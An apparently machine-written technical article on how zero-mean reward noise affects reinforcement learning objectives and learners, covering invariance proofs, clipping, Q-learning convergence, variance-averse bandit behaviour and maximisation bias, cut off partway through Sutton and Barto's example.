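# Zero-mean reward noise and perturbed rewards in reinforcement learning

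## What zero-mean noise leaves unchanged, and under which conditions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns to act by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The reward often contains an error. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) lists among the causes robot sensors whose readings depend on temperature and lighting, and human teachers whose feedback differs widely between individuals.

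Zero-mean reward noise is random error added to the reward that averages to zero for every state and action, given everything that came before. If a few conditions hold, this noise cannot change which behaviour is best, whereas biased errors can and so need correcting first.

### States, policies and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step $t$ the learner is in a state $s_t$, takes an action $a_t$, receives a reward $r_t$ and moves to the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. In a board game, the state is the position, the action is the move, and the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state.

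To compare policies one needs a single score for a long run of rewards. The standard choice is the discounted return,

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onwards. The Q-value of a state and an action is the average return if the learner takes that action first and follows the policy afterwards. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable in every state.

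The simplest case, called a bandit problem after the slot machine, has only one state. The learner repeatedly chooses which of several arms to pull, and the value of an arm is its average reward.

Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values. After each step, it moves one entry part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the highest estimated Q-value in the next state. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, using sampled actions to estimate a direction that raises expected reward.

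### The proof

Suppose the learner observes not $r_t$ but

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_t \mid h_t, s_t, a_t] = 0,$$

where $h_t$ stands for everything that happened before step $t$. The error can follow a bell curve or a coin flip. It can be large for one action and absent for another. Only its average matters.

Now fix a policy $\pi$. Its expected observed return splits into two parts:

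$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \tilde r_t\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon_t].$$

To find $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\varepsilon_t]$, average first within each possible history and then across histories. The inner average is zero by assumption, so the outer one is too, and the second sum vanishes. (Splitting an infinite sum this way needs errors whose typical size stays below some limit, which holds for any noise of bounded variance when $\gamma$ is below 1.)

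Every policy has the same expected return with zero-mean noise as without it. The noise therefore preserves both the ranking of policies and the differences in expected return between them. Doubling all rewards would also preserve the ranking, but it would double those differences.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) asked more generally which changes to a reward function leave which quantities unchanged. In their setting, the reward may depend on the next state. They define an S'-redistribution as any change to the reward that preserves its average over the possible next states for each state and action. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as covering any difference between two reward functions that does not affect expected reward.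 Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward functions give a policy the same Q-values exactly when they differ by an S'-redistribution, so a change that shifts any of these averages also changes some Q-value. In an appendix, they sketch the extension to rewards that are themselves random. The formal quantities of reinforcement learning start from an expectation, so they depend on the reward's distribution only through its mean.

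A reward error that depends on the next state can average zero in one environment but not in another. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and the error is +1 in one and −1 in the other, so the average error is zero. If the first state instead comes up three times in four, the average error becomes +0.5. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between two environments, such as a simulator and a real robot, redistributing reward across next states can leave the expected reward unchanged in the first environment and produce any expected reward in the second. An error that averages zero for every next state doesn't have this problem.

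### Fixed errors do not average out

The error must have mean zero given everything that came before, which is a stricter condition than having mean zero overall. Resampled noise, which takes a fresh value each time the learner receives a reward, can satisfy this condition, but fixed noise, which keeps one value for each action, cannot. Before the first visit to an action, the expected fixed error is zero. After that visit, the history contains information about the error, and the same error will recur on every later visit. More visits therefore make the estimate of the action's reward more precise without removing the error.

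Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and each has a single fixed error drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) added to its reward. A learner that measures these rewards perfectly will prefer the action with the largest error. On average, that action appears to be worth about 1.54, the expected maximum of ten standard normal draws. With a hundred actions, the figure rises to about 2.5. If the errors were instead redrawn at every visit, the average reward for each action would approach 0 as visits accumulated.

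The mistake in that example doesn't reduce the true reward because the actions are equally good, but it does when one action is better. Suppose one of two actions is better by 0.5, and each action's reward has a fixed error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The worse action then looks better in about 36% of cases, and more data won't lower that rate.

The fixed errors average to zero over possible draws for any policy chosen before they are drawn. But the learner selects its policy after the draw, and partly because of the errors, so they need not average to zero for the policy it selects.

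### Clipping can reverse the order

The proof also uses the fact that the average of reward plus error equals the average reward plus the average error. This step fails if the training code first passes the observed reward through a nonlinear function.

Zero-mean noise can change which action ranks higher if rewards are clipped, meaning that any reward above a limit is replaced by the limit. Suppose action A gives an average reward of 0.9, with an error of plus or minus 0.5 at equal odds, and action B always gives 0.8. A is better by 0.1. If the code clips rewards at 1, A's two possible rewards, 1.4 and 0.4, become 1 and 0.4, which average 0.7. B still gives 0.8, so it now ranks above A.

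This effect requires both noise and clipping. Without the noise, both rewards are below the limit, so clipping doesn't change them. Noise alone leaves A's average at 0.9. Clipping the noisy rewards reduces A's high rewards but not its low ones, which lowers the average. A lower limit would do the opposite. With a floor of 0.5 and no ceiling, A's reward would be 1.4 or 0.5, and the average of 0.95 would overstate it. The order also matters, since zero-mean noise added after clipping does not change the averages.

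### Caring about more than the average

Zero-mean noise can change the best policy when the objective isn't expected return. Someone who dislikes risk might score each of the same two actions by its mean reward minus half the variance. A's reward has a variance of 0.25, so A scores 0.9 − 0.125 = 0.775, while B has no variance and scores 0.8. B is now the better action because the objective penalizes variance. Skalse and colleagues name risk-sensitive reinforcement learning as a case where the distribution of the reward can matter and not only its mean, and they leave the exact invariances for future work.

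Avoiding the noisy action is a mistake for a learner meant to maximise expected return, but not for a risk-averse one.

### Q-learning still converges

An unchanged optimum would be of little use if noise stopped learners from ever finding it. For Q-learning with a table, known as tabular Q-learning, there is a reassuring theorem. With noisy rewards the update is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big[\tilde r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

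where $s'$ is the next state and $\alpha$, the step size, sets how far the entry moves. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, proved that for a finite number of states and actions and a discount below 1, the table converges to the optimal Q-values with probability 1 if the variance of the rewards stays bounded and the step sizes for each state and action satisfy

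$$\sum_t \alpha_t = \infty, \qquad \sum_t \alpha_t^2 < \infty.$$

(They write in terms of costs to minimise, which is the same problem with the sign flipped.)

The argument treats each update as a noisy version of an exact one. If the learner knew the true average rewards and transition probabilities, it could replace the bracket by its average. Each time it applied this exact update to every entry, the largest error in the table would shrink to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. The real bracket differs from its average by a random amount with mean zero, because both the next state and the reward are random. Reward noise adds to the reward's randomness, which the proof already has to handle.

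The first step-size condition lets the estimate move as far as it needs to, and the second, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, makes the steps shrink fast enough to keep the accumulated noise finite. A step of $1/n$ on the $n$th visit meets both conditions, and in a bandit it makes the estimate an ordinary average of the rewards so far. A step of $1/n^2$ breaks the first condition. When the survey tried it, learning stalled because the finite sum of the steps limited how far the estimate could move. A constant step $\alpha$ breaks the second condition, so the estimate never settles. In a bandit with reward standard deviation $\sigma$, it keeps fluctuating around the true value with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{\alpha/(2-\alpha)}$, which is about 0.23 for $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 1$. If the true values of two actions differ by only 0.1, the ranking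 of their estimates will keep changing for as long as the learner runs.

Different versions of the Q-learning convergence theorem cover different kinds of reward noise. Watkins and Dayan assumed bounded rewards in their 1992 proof, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, still states the theorem that way. Read literally, this assumption excludes Gaussian noise, the standard textbook choice, because Gaussian draws are unbounded. Tsitsiklis (1994), in *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, and Jaakkola and colleagues needed only finite variance, so their versions are the ones to use for Gaussian reward noise.

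### Every action, infinitely often

The demanding assumption is that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) points out that the first step-size condition already implies this, because the sum runs only over visits to one state and action, and finitely many steps of at most 1 can't add up to infinity. Watkins and Dayan called the visit requirement the most important condition of their theorem. They conceded that it may look strong, but argued that no method could guarantee an optimal policy with less.

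One common way to keep trying every action in every state is $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration (here $\varepsilon$ is a probability, not the reward error). The learner takes the action it currently estimates to be best with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and a random one otherwise. *Robbins-Monro conditions for persistent exploration learning strategies* (2018) gives this as a main example of a strategy that never stops exploring. The random choices ensure that the learner keeps trying every action in the states it revisits, but it must also keep returning to every state.

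Tsitsiklis's proof allows the choice of what to try next to depend on past experience, which he noted the earlier proof of Watkins and Dayan had implicitly excluded. This matters for reward noise because an unlucky reward makes an action look bad, and the learner then tries it less. The theorem still applies as long as the learner never stops trying the action entirely. A learner that always takes the best-looking action may stop for good, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

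Q-learning can learn about the best action while taking a different one, which makes its convergence easier to prove. Singh and colleagues explain that convergence proofs for on-policy algorithms, which update their values only from the behaviour they carry out, need more detailed assumptions about exploration.

### The price in samples

Convergence in the limit puts no figure on the waiting time. A bandit with two arms gives a rough one. Let the true averages differ by a gap $\Delta$, let each reward have standard deviation $\sigma$, and pull each arm $n$ times. Each sample average has variance $\sigma^2/n$, so the difference between them has standard error $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Asking for the gap to equal two standard errors gives

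$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}} = \Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{8\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

With a gap of 0.1 between the arms' mean rewards and a standard deviation of 1, it takes 800 pulls of each arm for the gap to equal two standard errors. With a standard deviation of 2, it takes 3,200. The worse arm will still have the higher average reward about 2% of the time. Three standard errors would reduce that to roughly one time in 700, but would take 1,800 pulls per arm in the first case and 7,200 in the second.

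The $\sigma$ in the formula covers all the randomness in the observed reward, both the true reward's own variation and the added noise. If the two are uncorrelated, their variances add, so noise with the same variance as the true reward doubles the number of pulls needed, and much smaller noise hardly changes it. If only one arm is noisy, as with actions A and B before clipping, that arm needs $4\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ pulls, or 100 for A's standard deviation of 0.5.

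If reward errors are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, their discounted sum over many steps has variance close to $\sigma^2/(1-\gamma^2)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this is about 50 times the variance of a single error, so a learner that judges an action by the whole return that follows it faces much more noise than there is in one reward. Policy-gradient estimates often use the whole return, which increases their variance.

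### From the objective to the learner

All of these sample counts assume a fixed number of pulls per arm, whatever the results. But a real learner's policy changes during training in response to the rewards it observes, including their errors. Different errors can therefore lead it to take different actions and collect different data. The invariance proof compares fixed policies with and without noise, so it doesn't cover how noise affects what an algorithm learns.

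In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) deliberately add zero-mean Gaussian noise to the reward, arguing that it makes the learner explore more widely. If they are right, noise that leaves the objective unchanged can still improve what a learner finds, and it could presumably also make it worse. The proof concerns only the objective, so it doesn't show how the noise affects learning.

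## A safe action against a noisy one: how value learners come to avoid variance

The smallest problem in which zero-mean noise changes a learner's behaviour has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 0, and the noisy action gives 1 or −1 with equal chance. Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that a standard learning rule ends up taking the safe action almost every time, even though both actions are worth 0 on average and a learner that maximises expected return has no reason to prefer either.

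The randomness in this bandit could come from the true reward or from its measurement, since the learner sees only the sum. *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026) treats it as measurement error. A recommendation algorithm highlights either product A, whose fit with customers it measures exactly, or product B, whose fit it measures with an error of plus or minus 1. The products are equally good, but the algorithm comes to highlight A. A platform with more accurate data on its own brand could therefore end up favouring that brand, even if nobody designed the algorithm to do so.

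### The theorem

The learner is $\varepsilon$-greedy. It estimates each action's value as the plain average of the rewards received from that action so far, and its exploration probability $\varepsilon_t$ can change from round to round. With two actions, it picks the one that looks worse with probability $\varepsilon_t/2$, because it explores by choosing uniformly between them.

The theorem puts two conditions on exploration:

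$$\varepsilon_t \to 0, \qquad \sum_t \varepsilon_t = \infty.$$

The first condition makes random choices increasingly rare, and the second ensures that the learner tries every action infinitely often. A rate of $1/t$ meets both. The rewards must also meet two conditions. One action must give a constant reward at least as high as the average reward of every other action, and the other actions' rewards must have continuous distributions that are symmetric around their averages. The proof also works for the coin flip between 1 and −1. Under these conditions, the probability that the learner takes the constant action tends to 1, which Haupt and Narayanan call perfect risk aversion.

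The learner still tries the noisy action infinitely often, so its average for that action converges to the true value of 0. Along the way, though, the average is always slightly above or below 0, and the learner's choice depends on which.

### Why low estimates last longer than high ones

Take a learner that never explores. It tries the noisy action once, and tries it a second time only if the first reward was good. Half the time the first reward is −1, so the learner drops the action and its estimate stays at −1. In the other half the first reward is 1, the learner pulls again, and the average becomes 1 or 0 with equal chance. The expected estimate is

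$$\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac14(1) + \tfrac14(0) = -\tfrac14,$$

although the action is worth 0. The expected total of the rewards is still zero, because $\tfrac12(-1) + \tfrac14(2) + \tfrac14(0) = 0$. The average comes out too low because the learner collects more data after a good start than after a bad one, and the extra data pull the high estimates down. Nothing pulls the low ones up.

With exploration, the learner returns to an action it has dropped, but slowly. Haupt and Narayanan follow the running total of the noisy action's rewards, $X_t$, which they call the advantage walk. The safe action's average is always 0, so the noisy action looks better exactly when $X_t$ is positive. While $X_t$ is positive, the learner pulls the noisy action in nearly every round, and the total changes quickly. While it is negative, a learner with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ pulls the noisy action only about once in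 20 rounds, so the total hardly moves. As a result, $X_t$ is negative most of the time, and the learner mostly prefers the safe action.

The proof uses the last time the total crossed zero, which lies further in the past as $t$ grows. If the total has been positive ever since, the learner has pulled the noisy action in almost all of those rounds, and the total has stayed above zero after every pull. A symmetric random walk stays positive for $n$ steps with probability about $1/\sqrt{\pi n}$ (here $\pi$ is the number 3.14…), which tends to zero. A negative total can last more easily because the learner has pulled the noisy action only a few times since the crossing. So the probability that the noisy action looks better goes to zero, and since $\varepsilon_t$ does too, the learner stops taking it.

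Many practical learners keep $\varepsilon$ fixed, which weakens the preference without removing it. A short calculation gives the size. Each pull adds a reward with mean zero, whatever rule decides when to pull, so $X_t$ always has expectation zero. After many rounds, its typical distance from zero is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}$ on the positive side and $\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$ on the negative side, the square roots of the pulling rates. Positive totals are larger, so they must be rarer for the expectation to stay at zero. The probability $p$ that the noisy action looks better is then

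$$p = \frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}}{\sqrt{1-\varepsilon/2}+\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 19%, and the learner takes the noisy action in about 22% of rounds, counting its random choices. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it takes the noisy action in about 7% of rounds.

Haupt and Narayanan's simulations suggest that the result doesn't depend much on the exact conditions. Skewed rewards led to the same near-total preference for the safe action. When they replaced the constant-reward action with one whose reward varied slightly, so that every action was noisy, the learner still took the least variable action most often and the most variable one least often, but it no longer settled completely on one action.

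### When the noisy action is better

If the noisy action has the higher mean, the two conditions on $\varepsilon_t$ ensure that the learner eventually learns this, so it avoids the noisy action only temporarily, though this can last a long time. In one of Haupt and Narayanan's simulations, the safe action gives a reward of 0, the noisy action gives a reward drawn uniformly between −1 and 1.2 (mean 0.1), and a third action always gives −1. With $\varepsilon_t = 1/t$, the learner was still taking the safe action more than half the time after 1,000 rounds.

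The exploration rate, $1/t$, explains much of this. Its sum over the first 1,000 rounds is about 7.5, and the random choices are spread over three actions, so each gets only about 2.5 random pulls. Because the sum grows like the logarithm of $t$, the run must be about 20 times longer to give the noisy action one more random pull on average. A learner whose first few pulls of the noisy action went badly may therefore stay with the safe one for longer than any practical run, even though the theorem guarantees that it will eventually leave. A rate that falls more slowly than $1/t$ would shorten the wait but lead to more random choices.

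Haupt and Narayanan worry that if applicants from a minority have more variable credit histories, a lender's algorithm could keep rejecting them for a long time even if they are more likely to repay. They extrapolate this from a bandit with two or three actions and don't test it on lending data.

### Reweighting and optimism

Haupt and Narayanan propose two fixes that change how the learner scores an action but leave the rewards it receives unchanged. The first divides each reward by the square root of the learner's probability of choosing that action at the time. A reward from an unlikely choice then counts for more, so the few times the learner tries the noisy action while it looks bad can move that action's estimate further.

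The calculation above shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the learner pulls the noisy action with probability $q$ in a round. Without reweighting, the round adds $q\sigma^2$ to the total variance, which is large when the action looks good and small when it looks bad. Dividing the reward by $\sqrt q$ makes this $q \cdot \sigma^2/q = \sigma^2$ in both cases, so the walk moves equally fast on both sides of zero and spends half its time on each. Dividing by $q$ itself is the usual way to get an unbiased estimate of an action's reward, but it overcorrects and makes the learner favor the noisy action. The variance per round becomes $\sigma^2/q$, which is larger when the action looks bad, and with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the noisy action would look better about 81% of the time. Haupt and Narayanan also found in simulation that the learner with unbiased estimates came to prefer the noisy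 action.

The theorem for reweighting covers only two actions with mean reward zero, one of them constant, and an exploration rate that falls more slowly than $t^{-1/2}$. (The theorem is printed with a positive exponent, which would push $\varepsilon_t$ above 1, but the companion result on regret has the minus sign.) In simulations, the learner was neutral when the exploration rate fell as $t^{-0.49}$ but averse to noise again when it fell as $t^{-1}$. Adding a third action that always gave a reward of −1 also restored the preference for the safe action.

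The second repair, optimism, works for any number of actions. The learner scores each action by

$$\text{average reward} + \rho\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times it has taken that action. The added bonus grows when the learner neglects an action, and this is the idea behind the well-known Upper Confidence Bound algorithm. Suppose that by round 1,000 the learner has pulled the noisy action 10 times and the safe one 990 times. With $\rho = 2$, the noisy action's bonus is about 1.66 and the safe one's about 0.17. Even if all ten noisy rewards were −1, the noisy action would have the higher score, and the learner would go back and check. Haupt and Narayanan show that the learner becomes neutral if $\rho$ is large enough. In their simulations $\rho = 2$ was enough and $\rho = 0.02$ was not.

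### Hot stoves and bumblebees

The organisation theorists Denrell and March had described this mechanism two decades earlier, in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001). They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They argued that people and firms that repeat whatever has worked will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are, and that this bias is strongest against risky and new options. Apparent risk aversion may therefore simply be a product of learning. Slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias, but also makes the learner more likely to persist with options that really are poor.

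Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that take smaller samples of options they currently rate as inferior, without avoiding them altogether. $\varepsilon$-greedy is one such learner, since it never abandons an action completely.

Bees provide the best-known animal example. In experiments by the biologist Leslie Real, blue artificial flowers always held 2 µl of nectar, while a third of the yellow ones held 6 µl and the rest were empty. Both colors averaged 2 µl, but bumblebees made about 85% of their visits to the blue flowers. The traditional explanation is that bees value nectar with diminishing returns, so 6 µl is worth less than three times as much to them as 2 µl. In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues showed that the preference can arise without this assumption. They simulated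 bees controlled by a small neural network that received the nectar volume unchanged, and let a genetic algorithm tune the learning rule over 500 generations, selecting only for the amount of nectar collected.

They then offered these bees one type of flower that always held 0.5 µl and another that held 1 µl half the time. The bees consistently preferred the constant flowers. Constant flowers had also been richer during the bees' evolution, which might have explained the preference, so Niv and colleagues evolved new populations without any variable flowers. Those bees also preferred the constant flowers when they first encountered variable ones.

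The bees' estimates mostly follow a simple rule. After a visit, the estimate $W$ for that type of flower moves towards the nectar received, $R$:

$$W \leftarrow W + \eta\,(R - W).$$

The step size $\eta$ evolved to a very high value, about 0.8. After an empty flower the estimate for the variable type is at most 0.2, and after a full one it is at least 0.8, while the estimate for the constant type stays at 0.5. So one empty flower is enough to send the bee to the constant type. The estimate then stays low until the bee happens to try a full variable flower, and the next empty one lowers it again. A high step size is still useful here, because the flower types swapped yields partway through each bee's life and a slow learner would have kept visiting the wrong ones.

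Niv and colleagues also proved that the variable flowers get fewer than half the visits at any positive step size, and that their share falls as the step size rises. The proof covers a simplified version of the rule and makes mild assumptions about how the bee chooses. The second result fits Denrell and March's point that slower adaptation reduces the bias.

### The Broken-Armed Bandit

In the cases so far, the two actions were equally good or the learner eventually found the better one. With a constant step size, the learner might settle permanently on a clearly worse action. In *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning*, Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) describe an example called the Broken-Armed Bandit. The left arm always gives a reward of 0. The right arm's reward averages 1, with a standard deviation of 2.5. They ran 100 Q-learning agents with a step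 size of 0.05, a slowly falling $\varepsilon$ and initial estimates that favoured the right arm. All the agents eventually switched to the left arm and stayed there. Vivanti and colleagues call this the Boring Areas Trap.

The mechanism is easiest to see if each pull stands alone and the learner estimates only the immediate reward:

$$Q \leftarrow 0.95\,Q + 0.05\,r.$$

While the learner keeps pulling the right arm, its estimate of that arm's value fluctuates around 1 with standard deviation $2.5\sqrt{0.05/1.95} \approx 0.40$. The left arm's estimate is exactly 0, so the left arm looks better only if the right arm's estimate falls 2.5 standard deviations below its mean. The chance of that at any given moment is only about 0.6%, but the estimate depends mainly on the last few dozen rewards, so it has a fresh chance to fall that far every few dozen pulls. On average, it first falls below 0 after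 between 500 and 1,000 pulls.

Then the learner switches to the left arm, and the right arm's estimate stays just below 0. The left arm's reward is always exactly 0, so its estimate doesn't change either. Only a random choice of the right arm can change which estimate is higher, and such choices become rare as $\varepsilon$ falls.

The step size matters enormously in this version because the average time until the first fall grows roughly like $e^{\Delta^2/(\alpha\sigma^2)}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the arms' means and $\alpha$ is the step size. If $\alpha$ were 0.01, the fall would have to be more than five standard deviations, which would typically take hundreds of millions of pulls to occur. Vivanti and colleagues also note that a very small step size nearly removes the trap but makes the agent learn slowly.

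If the left arm is also slightly noisy, the agent can return to the right arm. Vivanti and colleagues followed one agent that did not explore, with standard deviations of 7 for the right arm and 0.5 for the left. It switched to the left arm at pull 40 and returned at pull 320, after a run of poor rewards pushed the left arm's estimate below the right arm's frozen estimate. They call this a complementary error. It takes longer to occur when the left arm varies less.

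### The stated settings do not produce the trap

The paper itself uses the full Q-learning update instead of the one-step form, with a discount of 0.95:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow 0.95\,Q(a) + 0.05\,\big[r + 0.95 \max_{a'} Q(a')\big].$$

The learner now gets trapped on the left arm permanently only if the right arm's estimate falls below 0. When the left arm has the higher estimate, the learner pulls it and gets a reward of 0. The maximum in the update is the left arm's own estimate, so the update multiplies that estimate by $0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$. A positive estimate therefore shrinks by 0.25% with every pull. The right arm's estimate doesn't change while the learner pulls left, so if it is also positive, the left arm's estimate eventually falls below it and the learner returns to the right arm.

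That is very unlikely under these settings. While the learner pulls the right arm, its estimate fluctuates around $1/(1-0.95) = 20$ with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so zero is more than 11 standard deviations away. The paper is inconsistent about where the agents start. One equation sets the estimates to 20 and 0, but in the description of the experiment they start at the arms' mean rewards, 1 and 0. The second start is riskier because the estimate has to climb from 1 and could reach 0 on the way. But the average reward raises it by about 0.05 per pull, while the noise moves it up or down by about 0.125, and a standard approximation for a random walk with drift gives a chance of about 0.2% that it ever reaches 0. Out of 100 agents, probably none would fall into the trap, or perhaps one.

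Short visits to the left arm do follow from the stated settings. The left arm's correct Q-value is 19, because after one worthless pull the learner can return to the right arm, and exploratory pulls move the estimate towards this figure. The gap between the arms is then only 1, so an ordinary dip can put the left arm ahead. But at a value near 19, the left arm's estimate falls by about 0.05 per pull, so a lead of half a point disappears after about ten pulls. (Taking a maximum over noisy estimates also tends to overstate values, which is a separate effect.)

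So the reported trap follows from the one-step form of the update, but not from the stated update and parameters. Vivanti and colleagues call each pull an episode, and if their program ended the episode after each pull, adding no future value, the agents would behave as reported. That is a guess about the implementation. The one-step mechanism is sound either way, but the experiment isn't good evidence that Q-learning with a discount of 0.95 falls into this trap.

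### Adding noise to the constant arm

Vivanti and colleagues' remedy is to make the constant arm noisy too. Their scheme, adaptive symmetric reward noising, adds more noise where rewards vary less. During an initial training period the program records the size of each update to the Q-table, sorts the updates into bins by size, and computes the standard deviation $S_b$ of the rewards in each bin $b$. From then on, every reward that falls in bin $b$ gets normally distributed noise with mean zero and standard deviation

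$$N_b = \sqrt{S_{\max}^2 - S_b^2},$$

where $S_{\max}$ is the largest standard deviation of any bin. Independent variances add, so the rewards in every bin end up with the same total variance. The program draws the noise afresh each time, after the reward is known, so this is resampled zero-mean noise and the best policy stays the same.

With this noise, most of the 100 agents ended up on the right arm, and their number was still slowly rising at the end. The one-step form predicts this. If the noise gives the left arm a standard deviation of 2.5, its estimate also fluctuates by about 0.40. The right arm's frozen estimate is just below 0, so the left arm's estimate will usually fall below it within a few dozen pulls. The agent therefore no longer gets stuck on the left arm. It returns to the right arm and typically stays there for many hundreds of pulls before switching to the left by mistake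 again.

The bins don't match the arms exactly. A reward from the right arm that is close to its estimate causes a small update, so it gets extra noise too. The bin with the largest updates contains the most extreme rewards from both ends of the distribution, so its standard deviation is higher than that of the right arm as a whole. The scheme therefore tends to add more noise than is needed to equalise the two arms.

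It also matters that the low-variance arm was the worse one. Vivanti and colleagues define a boring area as having both a low variance and a low mean. If the constant arm were the better one, its estimate would never fall without added noise, and the learner would rarely leave it. Adding noise would cause unlucky runs on the good arm and make the learner sometimes leave it. The scheme uses only variance, so it doesn't distinguish between these two situations.

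### People farming on Mars

The idea of adding noise came from an experiment with people. *Learning in noise* (Gureckis and Love, 2009) used a task called Farming on Mars, in which participants' choices change the rewards on offer. The option with the larger immediate reward yields less in the long run, so participants have to try the other option for a while to discover that it is better.

Gureckis and Love varied where the noise appeared. Noise in the cues indicating the task's current state strongly impaired participants' ability to find the best strategy. The same amount of variability in the rewards did much less harm and in some situations improved performance, an improvement Gureckis and Love attribute to exploration. Vivanti and colleagues report that the experiment used four levels of normally distributed reward noise, and that low noise helped while high noise hurt because it masked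 the signal.

Gureckis and Love's result supports adaptive noising only indirectly, because their explanation doesn't require one option to be noisier than the other. Their participants faced a misleading difference between immediate rewards, and noise may have helped by making that difference harder to see. In the Broken-Armed Bandit, the immediate rewards already favor the better arm, and the added noise helps by undoing an unlucky estimate. Ma and colleagues' proposal to perturb rewards to widen exploration is closer to what Gureckis and Love observed.

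### A test in a driving simulator

Vivanti and colleagues also tried their scheme on a harder problem, training a deep Q-network (a neural network that estimates Q-values) to steer a car through a suburban neighbourhood in the AirSim simulator from a single camera image. The network started with weights already trained on another landscape, and training lasted 2,500 games, about nine hours on one laptop. Once adaptive noise began after game 1,000, the car drove for longer than without noise, whereas noise with a fixed standard deviation of 0.1 on every reward shortened its drives.

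The contrast with uniform noise suggests that where one adds the noise matters, but the evidence is thin. Vivanti and colleagues compare one training curve per method and don't report the spread over repeated runs, although they stress how sensitive such training is to its starting point. They also plot the longest drive among the last 20 games, and a maximum rises with the spread of the results as well as with their average. For normally distributed drive times, the best of 20 lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a car that drove more erratically would score better even if its average drive were no longer. Average drive times over several runs would settle the question.

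### The Manipulative Consultant

Vivanti and colleagues also make the bolder claim that any method that trains a value estimate by reducing its prediction error will steer the agent towards low-variance areas, where that error is smaller. They compare the value estimate to an investment consultant who is paid for accurate forecasts and so could recommend dull investments because their returns are easy to predict. They call this the Manipulative Consultant problem.

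Ordinary value learning doesn't work like this. Take the squared error of an estimate $Q$ for an action whose reward has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q - r)^2\big] = (Q-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The expected squared error is larger for a noisy action because it includes the reward variance $\sigma^2$, but $\sigma^2$ doesn't depend on $Q$, so it doesn't affect the expected update. That update is proportional to $\mu - Q$, so it moves the estimate towards the true mean $\mu$ for noisy and safe actions alike. A false low estimate for the noisy action could reduce the total error later by keeping the agent away from that action, but the update is computed from past data and doesn't include the effect of $Q$ on the agent's future choices.

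The experiment by Vivanti and colleagues doesn't show such steering either. They found that the average size of the updates was smaller for agents on the constant arm than for agents on the noisy one, and that adaptive noise removed the difference, as one would expect from the variances alone. They concede that the loss doesn't affect the policy in this experiment, since no neural network is trained on it.

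The claim is partly right. When an agent drifts into a low-variance area for some other reason, such as an unlucky run of rewards, its prediction error falls while its reward gets worse. In the Broken-Armed Bandit, even a perfectly accurate estimate has an expected squared error of 6.25 on the right arm, compared with 0 on the left. Someone who watched only the error would think that training was going well. Someone who used the error to choose between trained agents would pick the ones on the worse arm. There would then be a real preference for low variance, but it would come from the person's selection rule.

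## Q-learning's overestimation of noisy actions

The learners in the last section avoided noisy actions because low estimates lasted longer than high ones. Q-learning can also make the opposite mistake and choose a noisy option over a better safe one. Each update moves an estimate towards the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and the maximum in this target causes the mistake. The target should contain the true value of the best action in the next state $s'$, but the learner has only estimates of the action values, and the highest estimate is often too high by chance.

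This happens even if every estimate is right on average. The maximum is never below the estimate for the truly best action and is sometimes above it, so

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_a Q(s',a)\big] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a)\big].$$

The difference between the two sides is the maximisation bias. The same selection error made the best of ten worthless actions look good when each had a fixed error. Resampled noise also causes this bias as long as the estimates are based on a limited number of rewards.

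### Sutton and Barto's example

Sutton and Barto (2018) give the standard example in the *Temporal-Difference Learning* chapter of their textbook. Every episode starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left also gives 0 but leads to state B, where each of many actions ends the episode with a normally distributed reward of mean −0.1 and variance 1. Going left therefore loses 0.1 on average, whatever the learner does in B.

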